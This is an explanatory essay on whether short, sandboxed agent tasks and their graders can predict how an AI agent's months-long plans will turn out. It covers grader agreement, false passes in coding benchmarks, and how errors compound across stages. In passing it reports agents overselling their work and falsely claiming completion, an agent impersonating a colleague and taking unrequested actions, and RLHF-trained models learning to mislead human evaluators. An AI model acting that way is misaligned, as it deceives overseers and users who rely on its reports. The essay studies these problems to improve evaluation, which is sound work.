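# Can short, sandboxed agent tasks show how an AI's long-term plans will turn out?

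## Why short episodes are proposed as stand-ins for long plans

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it act. The model picks a step, such as running a command or sending an email. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. Companies already give agents jobs that would take a skilled person hours, and a few have begun giving them jobs that run for months.

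Overseers can usually find out whether an agent fixed a bug. It is much harder for them to judge whether its plan for the next six months is a good one, because most of the evidence does not exist yet. A long plan here means a course of action that runs for months in the open world, where other people and firms can respond to it. One proposal is to check agents on short tasks, often inside a closed test environment, and use the results in place of a direct judgment of the long plan, which nobody can yet make. An early, checkable result used this way is a stand-in, or what statisticians call a surrogate. A drug trial, for example, may measure blood pressure because strokes take years to count.

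### A business for an agent to run

Suppose a company wants an agent to launch a subscription software business and run it for six months. The agent will have to choose a product, build it, set a price, find customers and keep them. Before funding the business, the company's overseers can check the agent's work on a few smaller tasks. They can ask it to fix billing code that charges customers twice, then test the repair. They can read a pricing page it wrote. They can also spend an afternoon having it run a simulated two-week advertising campaign with invented customers and pretend money.

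Real versions of this arrangement exist. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, the startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, put $100,000 in an account and told an agent named Luna to build a profitable business. After four months, Luna had lost $62,000. In a shorter trial that began on November 30, 2026, the same company had three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen had lost money when the trial stopped. The model with the best average result, a loss of $89 per business, had made no sales and had spent little. That ranking is hard to interpret, because many sound businesses lose money in their first three days and such a short contest favors whichever model spends least.

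### Why overseers look for work they can check

Training and testing a model both require a person or program to judge whether it did well. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments from his time at OpenAI, Leike (2024) treated this as answering a yes-or-no question that has a true answer the supervisor cannot look up. His examples ranged from which of two chatbot replies is better to whether an agent harmed anyone over a long series of actions. At the time, developers could mostly pay people to answer such questions, but Leike expected that to stop working as the tasks got harder.

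Overseers can't rely much on an agent's own account of its work. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. This happens mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check, where an overseer would most want an honest account. Watching everything the agent does is also difficult. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) points out that the volume and complexity of a long-running agent's activity can exceed what its users can follow.

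Researchers have pursued two ways around this. The first, scalable oversight, tries to make people better judges of the hard work itself, for instance by having other models point out flaws. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The second, easy-to-hard generalization, trains a model on cases that people can label correctly and relies on it to do well on cases that they cannot. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) and several later experiments study this approach. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes it from weak-to-strong generalization, which assumes that people may label the hard cases, but unreliably, whereas easy-to-hard work allows for having no labels on them at all.

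*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "true task", which is what the developers want done, from a "training proxy", which is a related task that is easier to train for. In its example from AI safety research, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The paper also points out that if nobody can evaluate performance on the true task, nobody can directly measure whether skill at the proxy carried over to it.

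The software business is in one respect an easier case than the work that mainly concerns Bowkis and colleagues. Human judgment of that work is systematically flawed, so waiting may not help, and a mistake could be catastrophic. A business eventually produces accounts, so its overseers could let the agent run it for six months and then check them. But that would give them only one result, at the full cost of the run, and too late to change the decision to start.

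*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an essay on tasks that are unsafe to verify, describes three ways to train an economically productive AI. A developer could train it to maximize the value of a virtual trading wallet, the value of a real one, or the valuation of a whole company by any legal means. According to the essay, each step brings the feedback closer to what the developer cares about but adds financial and legal risk. The simulated advertising campaign is near the virtual-wallet end of this sequence.

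### What an episode offers

An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the instruction until a person or a program grades the result. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which models learn from scored attempts. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that work over many steps, defines an episode in nearly the same way, as one complete attempt ending in success, failure or a time-out. It distinguishes an episode from a session, which is a continuous stretch of interaction with a user and may contain several episodes or only part of one.

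The grader is the person or program that decides whether the episode succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, divides graders into code, models and human experts. Code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can reject a good answer that takes an unexpected form. A model handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against people's. Human experts set the standard for the other two but are slow and expensive. In the software business, a suite of tests would probably grade the billing fix, while a person or a model with a list of criteria would grade the pricing page. The campaign's score comes from the simulation, so it depends partly on the designers' assumptions about how customers behave.

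The same guide distinguishes the transcript, a record of everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, a grader can check whether the reservation is in the database. A large part of the appeal of short episodes is that the outcome is available as soon as the run stops.

Many episodes take place in a sandbox, a closed test environment built so that the agent's actions have no effect outside it. If the agent sends a thousand invoices to the wrong people, nobody outside the sandbox receives them. Overseers can also reset the environment and run the same task again, whereas a company cannot launch the same business twice into the same market. Only repeated runs show how often a model succeeds at a task, because it may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

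Short episodes also produce far more results, which is a major advantage for training because it needs large numbers of scored attempts. In six months, a developer could run and grade about 8,760 half-hour episodes one after another on a single machine, and far more in parallel, while a single six-month run would yield one final result.

Some researchers doubt that testing beforehand can be relied on this much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the sequences of actions open to an agent designed for flexible use, and that most companies can't afford broad testing of many-step behavior. It recommends that people supervise agents while they run. But a supervisor who must approve or stop a step in a six-month plan still has to judge it before its later consequences appear.

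### Five kinds of length

"Short" and "long" each cover several quantities, and an episode can be short by one measure and long by another.

Calendar time is the simplest measure of a task's length, and it records how long the work takes in the real world. Simulated time is the time that passes inside the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that each run of Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which an agent manages a vending-machine business, covers a full simulated year, though no real supplier or customer lives through that year.

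A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured in human working time, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the task. The main source of these figures is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR has skilled people attempt most of its tasks, fits a curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The eight hours in an eight-hour time horizon are human working time, not the time an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do. The measure is also hard to extend to tasks that take months. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) observes that most human tasks of that length require collaboration, whereas every task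 in its suite is self-contained. METR adds that if a model had a three-year time horizon, it would be unclear whether the model matched a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone.

Many researchers use "horizon" to mean the number of steps, which can mislead in either direction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and those two actions did the damage. Wang and colleagues also note that repeated failures can stretch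 a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a high count may reflect a struggling agent more than a demanding task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) deals with this by counting the fewest actions an ideal agent would need.

Depth of dependence is the extent to which later steps depend on earlier ones. METR notes that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Debugging a complex system is different because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Researchers sometimes approximate this depth by counting nested sub-goals and branching decisions, as in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, but two plans with equal counts can still differ in how much harm a bad early choice does later.

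The last factor is the delay before anyone knows the result, which need not match the length of the work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude spent 11 days, largely unaided, writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Once the proof was written, checking it did not require waiting for events in the world. By contrast, raising a subscription price takes one edit, but the cancellations arrive over the following months. Delay also makes it harder to learn from a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to an agent's separate choices, notes that a single final score does not show which of many earlier decisions mattered.

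For the software business the five lengths might look like this, with invented but plausible figures:

| Length | Billing fix | Simulated campaign | Six-month business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 20 minutes | One afternoon, for 14 simulated days | Six months |
| Human working time | Two hours | Three days | Several people for half a year |
| Steps | 40 | 600 | Tens of thousands |
| Dependence | Within one piece of code | Each day's spending builds on the last | Most choices rest on the early ones about product and price |
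| Delay before the result | Seconds, once the tests run | None after the simulation ends | Weeks for a price change, a year for the first annual renewals |

Making the simulated campaign longer would add steps and perhaps dependence between them, but it would still not include the annual renewals, which fall due after the six months end.

### Three questions

A company that watches the agent repair the billing code and then lets it run the business makes three separate assumptions, knowingly or not.

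People may grade the episode incorrectly. The tests might pass even though the fix broke refunds, or a reviewer might approve a pricing page that misstates the cancellation terms. A grading mistake carries over into everything the company infers from the episode.

A good episode may not predict a good long-run result, even when the grading is perfect. A campaign may make money in the simulation, but the real one may lose money because a rival cuts its price or because the customers it attracts leave in the fourth month.

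Graded episodes can be used to train a model as well as measure it, which raises the question of whether the trained model will behave well on long plans. Training pushes the model toward whatever the graders reward. From thousands of graded campaigns, it might learn habits that would serve a business for years, or it might learn to make a fortnight look good at the expense of the following month.

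Bowkis and colleagues break the case for training proxies into similar parts. Performance on the proxy has to indicate performance on the true task, and both that link and the performance itself have to hold up when the agent moves from training to real use. They worry less about the move than about the link, partly because developers can keep training an agent on data from its deployment. In the software business, developers would first have to wait for the same slow results that led the overseers to use short episodes.

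## How reliably people judge the outcome of a short episode

The most worrying mistake a grader can make is to mark a failed episode as a success (a false pass), because this makes the agent look more dependable than it is. A false fail wastes good work and distorts comparisons between models, but it rarely leads anyone to trust an agent too much.

To grade the billing fix from the software business, someone has to decide what "fixed" means, look at evidence of what the agent did, and compare the two. The definition may leave out refunds, the evidence may not show them, or a tired reviewer may miss a failure visible on the screen.

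### What the grader sees

The final state is the easiest evidence to check. A program can create a test customer, run a billing cycle and count the charges. But this check misses problems it wasn't designed to detect, including damage the agent did elsewhere along the way. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a run in which a user wanted to compare two shops' delivery options for a coolant sensor. The agent put the sensor in a shopping cart without being asked. Someone who checked only the delivery information would not have noticed.

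Screenshots show more of the path, but the grader has to spot the screenshot that matters. In another run, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters and sorted the results by price, but did not choose a cheaper car that was visible in the results. An annotator was at first inclined to trust it. In a third run, the agent found the right maps of Brooklyn but never gave the user the list. The annotator who described these cases admitted to giving too much credit to work that looked methodical.

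AI graders have similar trouble. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of using a language model to grade smartphone agents. When the model was given only the last screen, its verdict matched people's on 76% to 84% of runs, depending on the model. A simple grader given 48 screenshots spread over the run matched people on 85% to 91%. Some graders focused on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished the job earlier. Others accepted a screen that looked right without checking the answer on it. In a few cases, the change that mattered did not appear in any screenshot.

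A full log should settle many of these cases, but it takes a long time to read. In *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labeled every step that agents took in 305 desktop-computer tasks, some hundreds of steps long. Labeling one task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. A company could label a handful of important episodes this way, but not the thousands that make short tasks attractive.

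### What counts as success

Graders with the same evidence can still apply different standards. Rosset and colleagues asked whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they had to settle many cases by convention. They assumed that most users would not mind if an agent booked a restaurant table through a different site from the one they named, or if it rounded $5.95 to $6, but that users would not forgive an agent for buying a warranty they had not requested.

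They also graded process separately from outcome. Outcome is whether the user got what they wanted, and process is how well the agent carried out the steps given the obstacles it met. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The same distinction applies to the six-month business, which could fail despite sensible decisions or make money through luck.

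Writing the standard down helps, but the written standard can also be wrong. When Rosset and colleagues had a language model write scoring lists, the model often added requirements the user had never stated. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and then songs by one of its performers. The list also required links and ticket prices, so the run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. On a corrected list, the run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

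### How often graders agree

Researchers usually test graders by having two or more people judge the same runs independently. The simplest measure is the share of runs on which they give the same verdict. That figure can flatter them, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks closely. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

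Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would match if each kept their own pass rate but gave verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90% of runs and agree on 90% of them. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.44. If each had passed half the runs, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

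In the smartphone study, nine graduate students graded 931 runs. Two to four of them judged each run independently, using the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. Pairs of graders agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. In the end, they labeled about 53% of the runs as successes. If every grader labeled runs as successes at roughly that rate, 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77.

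Agreement was higher in *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Two annotators read 216 complete logs of agents working with simulated tools and gave the same verdict on 210, or 97%. Each case had its own written criteria. In one, a user asks the agent to book theater tickets for "the product leads", and the agent has to find out who those people are before it books. However, the annotators were judging whether the agent had acted safely, not whether it had done the job well. People would probably agree less about a pricing page, because nobody can write such definite criteria for one.

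Rosset and colleagues found lower agreement among outside annotators who graded 106 web tasks. The annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 tasks, which gave a kappa of 0.57. They agreed even less about process, with a kappa of 0.45 for a yes-or-no verdict and 0.36 when the researchers converted detailed scores into passes and fails.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Whether a smartphone agent completed its task | 88.4% |
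| Chen, Hu and colleagues | Whether an agent acted safely, under written criteria | 97.2% |
| Rosset and colleagues | Whether a web agent achieved the user's goal | κ = 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Whether it carried out the steps well | κ = 0.36 to 0.45 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Whether a step completed a subgoal | κ = 0.94 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Whether a step made progress toward a subgoal | κ = 0.87 |

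The last two rows show that people can agree closely about an agent's process if they have training, many hours and a narrow question about each step. Even then, they agreed less about whether a step made progress than about whether it finished something. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, which a grader could reasonably count as progress or not. People also agreed less (κ = 0.85) about whether a subgoal was feasible, since an option that seems to be missing may be in a menu nobody has opened. An overseer watching a half-finished business plan would mostly have to judge progress and feasibility.

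People also find it harder to judge work that the user never sees. In *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of successful ride-booking runs and chose the more efficient one. They agreed least when the two runs differed only in the number of calls the agent made to its software tools. An extra call can be wasted effort or a sensible check before booking.

### Agreement is not correctness

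Two graders can agree and both be wrong, especially if they see the same incomplete evidence or believe the same confident summary. Rosset and colleagues tested this on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs labeled by experts who had agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. A new expert checked the actions and screenshots from 30 of the runs labeled as successes and judged that 8 had failed. In one of those 8, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

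That would make 8 of the 30 passes, or 27%, false. With so few runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. Only one new expert judged the runs, using Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, so some of the 8 may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight. Still, many passes were open to dispute despite the 89% agreement.

In the study of 106 web tasks, annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, about one in six, after reading an AI grader's reasoning. Of these changes, 31 were from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the grader, but at least some of the changes were real corrections, because anyone could check the examples they described, such as the cheaper Porsche, on the screen. Agreement between annotators hardly changed, with kappa going from 0.57 to 0.53, so measuring agreement alone would have shown no improvement.

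### Code that passes its tests

Software offers the best measurements of how far a cheap grader departs from a demanding one. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and it grades an AI-written fix by running tests. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, would also read the change and decide whether to merge it into the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. ("PR" stands for pull request, a proposed change to the code.)

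The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the tests. Maintainers decided whether they would merge each change without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected. To check that assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing changes for 27 problems, and they found only one problem where a valid change had failed the tests.

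METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

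Only some of these rejections were false passes in the strict sense. Some changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were rejected because they ignored the project's conventions or were badly written. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The gap was about the same size, so maintainers being fussy about final details does not explain it.

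The 68% figure also shows how much a single expert's verdict can vary. The maintainers thought the human changes were, on average, about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they mostly disagreed with the original decisions over finishing touches. They were also reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks. METR adjusted for the maintainers' extra strictness by assuming it affected AI-written and human-written code in the same proportion, which may not be quite right.

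METR did not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. Newer models may also do better. In METR's data the gap seemed to widen over time, but the evidence was weak, and the trend lost statistical significance when METR included only the leading model of each period.

A smaller METR review from August 2025 found problems that tests had missed. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests on 38% of its attempts. METR staff read 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge, though four had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change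 that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task. The estimate was rough, and the people who made it did not maintain the projects.

For the software business, passing tests would be decent evidence that the agent had stopped the double charges. It would be weaker evidence that the code would be easy to build on over the next six months. Some defects also appear only after a reviewer has approved the change.

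### Auditing and replacing the tests

Some benchmarks contain faulty tests. After finding serious problems in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34% of the public set. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

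The faults both lowered and raised scores. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing a feature, and so rejected working code. Others covered too little of the requested feature and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the AI-assisted review put it at 4.1%. Incomplete tests may be easier to miss because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad fix passes.

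The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may have been good solutions that happened to meet an unstated requirement. Others were probably incomplete fixes or answers the model had memorized in training.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build the maintainer's judgment into the grading. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for the AI coding company Cognition, spending over 40 hours on each. They listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change, and a solution with any of those faults scores zero. The grading combines ordinary tests, limits on which files the agent may touch, and a language model's assessment of code quality. Any tests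 the agent writes must fail on the original, unfixed code. Before a task entered the benchmark, its author tried to earn a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and wrote an unusual but valid one to check that the grading accepted it.

Cognition measured a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. The standard is still partly a matter of taste. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed a multi-line warning and behaved exactly like the maintainer's version. It failed because the code relied on an assumption that a later change could break. In June 2026 the same model, then the best performer, scored 51.8% on the full set of tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

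Newer models still lose about half the available marks. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists scores on a second version of FrontierCode as of November 9, 2026: 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The two versions differ, so these scores do not measure progress since June. They also don't show how many false passes ordinary tests would give the newest models. Measuring that would take another study like METR's.

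### What a pass is worth

An overseer needs to know how likely a pass is to reflect a real success, which depends on both the grader and how often the agent succeeds. If an agent attempts 1,000 tasks like the billing fix and succeeds at half of them, a grader that passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures will pass 450 good episodes and 100 bad ones. About 82% of those 550 passes are real successes.

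The same grader can be adequate for easy tasks and badly misleading for hard ones. If the agent truly succeeds at only 10% of 1,000 harder tasks, the grader passes 90 of the 100 successes and 180 of the 900 failures. The agent then seems to succeed 27% of the time, and only a third of the tasks the grader passes are real successes.

Real graders vary widely. Rosset and colleagues compared three AI graders with human verdicts on the 106 web tasks: one from a benchmark called WebVoyager, another called WebJudge, and their own Universal Verifier. Applying the same calculation to their error rates gives:

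| Grader | Successes it passes | Failures it passes | Real passes if half of episodes succeed | Real passes if a tenth succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 20% | 82% | 33% |
| WebVoyager's grader | 88% | 60% | 59% | 14% |
| WebJudge | 88% | 40% | 69% | 20% |
| Universal Verifier | 69% | 8% | 90% | 49% |

The Universal Verifier's passes are more reliable, but it rejects nearly a third of successful episodes. Giving the two older graders a stronger language model reduced their false passes but also made them reject more successes. All of these rates are measured against human verdicts, some of which the expert recheck suggests are wrong.

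A second grader can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the invented example, requiring two such graders to approve would raise the share of passes that are real from 82% to about 95%, but it would also reject 19% of good work. If both graders use the same incomplete tests, the second adds little. False passes also accumulate when a plan depends on many graded stages.

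The error rates can also change once developers use the verdicts for training. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained copies of a smartphone agent with four different graders, then tested them all with the same reliable checker. The copy trained with a rule-based program reached a peak success rate of 54.6% on easy tasks, compared with 39.9% to 45.4% for those trained with AI graders. Two of the AI graders were equally accurate overall, and the one that gave fewer false passes produced a slightly better agent. That advantage had disappeared by the end of training on the full set of tasks, so this is only weak evidence that false passes do more damage than false fails.

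Training can also make failures harder for people to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The models were much weaker than today's, and the evaluators had little time and were not grading agents. If training raised the grader's false-pass rate in the invented example by the same 24 points, from 20% to 44%, the share of passes that were real would fall from 82% to 67%.

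## How errors compound from single stages to a whole plan

Most long plans depend on many stages, and a modest chance of error at each one can become a large chance of error overall. In the invented grading example, 450 of the grader's 550 passes, or about 82%, were real successes. If the software business depends on ten stages that have all passed this grader, and mistakes at different stages are independent, the chance that all ten stages are sound is (450/550)¹⁰, or about 13%. Requiring a second, unrelated grader to approve each stage would raise that chance to about 62%.

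Graders' mistakes are often related, though. If the same test suite checks every stage and never covers refunds, bad stages will cluster in the plans where refunds matter. The chance that all ten stages are sound would then be above 13%, and possibly as high as 82%. But a plan with one bad stage would probably have several.

### Multiplying the stages

The same arithmetic applies to the agent's own failures, even when the grading is perfect. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, use it to predict how often an agent should complete a long task, given how often it passes each stage separately. They start from the chain rule of probability. The chance of passing two stages is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second once the first has succeeded. For n stages, this becomes:

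P(all stages succeed) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here r₂, for example, is the chance that the agent passes stage 2 in a full run in which stage 1 went well. The equation holds for any task that requires every stage, but an overseer who has only run short episodes does not know the r values. The overseer can measure something similar by starting the agent from a checkpoint, a saved state in which the earlier stages are already complete and correct. If q₂ is the agent's chance of passing stage 2 from its checkpoint, and so on, then putting the q values in place of the r values gives the product baseline:

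P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

An agent that passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time should complete both 72% of the time. If every stage has the same chance of success, p, the baseline for n stages is pⁿ.

Small differences in p, the chance of getting each step right, matter a great deal in long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of completing a task falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 69-step task slightly less than half the time. At 99.9%, it can manage 692 steps before its chances fall below half. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. An overseer would also need hundreds of short episodes to tell a 99% agent from a 99.9% agent with much confidence.

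The product baseline relies on three assumptions. The first is that the plan has a known list of stages that must all succeed. A business doesn't always have one, since an agent whose search advertising fails can try email instead. The second is that the agent's own work on one stage leaves it in a position like the checkpoint from which the next stage's test starts. If the agent stores prices in an unusual but valid way, a test that starts from somebody else's billing system may not show how it will handle its own. The third is that the agent doesn't go back to repair a stage it has failed. When a plan has branches or retries, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating how one stage leads to another, though a simulator adds errors of its own.

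Multiplying an average pass rate across stages can also underestimate how many projects an agent will complete. Suppose an agent passes every stage of easy projects and 60% of the stages of hard ones, and half of its projects are easy. If each project has four stages, the agent will complete all of the easy projects and 13% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. Multiplying its average pass rate of 80% across four stages gives only 41%. Peng and colleagues therefore multiply the pass rates within each task first and then average the results.

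### Comparing the prediction with a full run

Peng and colleagues call the mismatch between the prediction and the agent's actual success rate the horizon residual:

horizon residual = ln(P expected / P observed)

The logarithm is natural, so the residual is measured in nats. A residual of zero means the agent did as well on the whole task as its stage results predicted. A positive residual means it did worse, and a negative one means it did better. Each 0.69 nats above zero halves the agent's success rate relative to the prediction.

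In the paper's example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from a checkpoint. The baseline for completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and an agent that matched it would have no special difficulty with long tasks. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats, which means it succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted.

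If overseers can also grade each stage of the full run, they can divide the residual among the stages by comparing each q with the matching r. Peng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the four repairs have residuals of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. It would then make sense to start with the third repair, although a mistake in the first may have caused the problem there.

Measuring a residual still takes a fair number of full runs. If an overseer tried each repair 50 times and the whole task 50 times, and saw five complete successes, Peng and colleagues' uncertainty formula would put the true shortfall between about 1.7-fold and 10-fold. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only five complete successes. For the software business, 50 full runs would mean running 50 businesses for six months each.

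Grading errors can also distort the residual. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which reviewers disagreed with 1.4% of verdicts from purpose-written tests, but 32.4% of verdicts from tests that a benchmark had inherited from old code changes. Errors at the higher rate could easily hide a small residual or create a false one.

### Why agents fail more on longer tasks

Success might fall as a task gets longer for three main reasons. A longer task has more stages, each of which can go wrong. The stages may also be harder, as winning back a lost customer is probably harder than writing a pricing page. Finally, the agent's earlier work may make its later work harder, for instance because it has patched the billing code thirty times and nobody can follow it any more. Separate tests of each stage would miss only the last of these problems completely.

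Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, tested directly whether errors compound. They arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, in which the fixes affected the same code. In one version, they replaced the agent's earlier fixes with the projects' own before giving it the next bug. In the other, the agent kept working on the code it had changed. Across seven models and three ways of managing their context, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs when they started from corrected code and 36.5% when they started from code they had changed themselves.

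The later bugs were no harder in themselves. Starting from corrected code, GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs. When it worked from code with its own earlier changes, it fixed 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2%. In the standard setup, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs (48%) were on bugs that the same model had fixed from corrected code. Some of those failures may be due to chance, but chance would not explain the steady decline from first to third bugs.

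Agents more often did too little than too much. In one chain, the project's own fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. A later test then failed even though the agent had made the right change for the later bug. Letting agents keep their conversation history hardly helped (36.9%), probably because the faults were already in the code.

By contrast, inherited damage made little difference to the chance of fixing every bug in a chain. Agents did so in 20.0% of chains when each bug started from corrected code, and in 17.0% when they inherited their own changes. Treating 20.0% as the prediction and 17.0% as the result gives a residual of about 0.16 nats. The difference is probably small because a chain succeeds only if every fix passes, and fixes that pass usually leave less damage behind. Most of the drop from 58.9% to 36.5% seems to have come from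 chains in which the agent had already failed a bug. Inherited damage would matter more to a business, which can survive a few failures but has to keep working with their results.

The chains were short, and Jin and colleagues kept only those in which another model had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from corrected code. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied longer sequences in *SWE-Milestone*. They reconstructed the histories of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a substantial piece of new functionality, and had agents build them one after another. Agents scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from the project's real code. When they built on their own code, the highest score was 38.03%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

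A residual compares predicted and actual success on a whole project, so the gap between 80% and 38.03% is not one. Both scores are averages over single milestones. They are also not success rates, because they give partial credit, combining the share of required features that work with a penalty for breaking old ones. Agents fully completed a much lower share of milestones, at most 13.37%. If 80% were a success rate, the baseline for a project with 14 milestones, the average here, would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. We would then need to compare that baseline with the share of runs that completed all 14 milestones, which Deng and colleagues do not give.

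The gap is still good evidence that earlier work made later work harder, because adding more milestones would not by itself lower the average score per milestone. Deng and colleagues also found that agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate as a project went on, but were held back because they broke working features faster than they could repair them.

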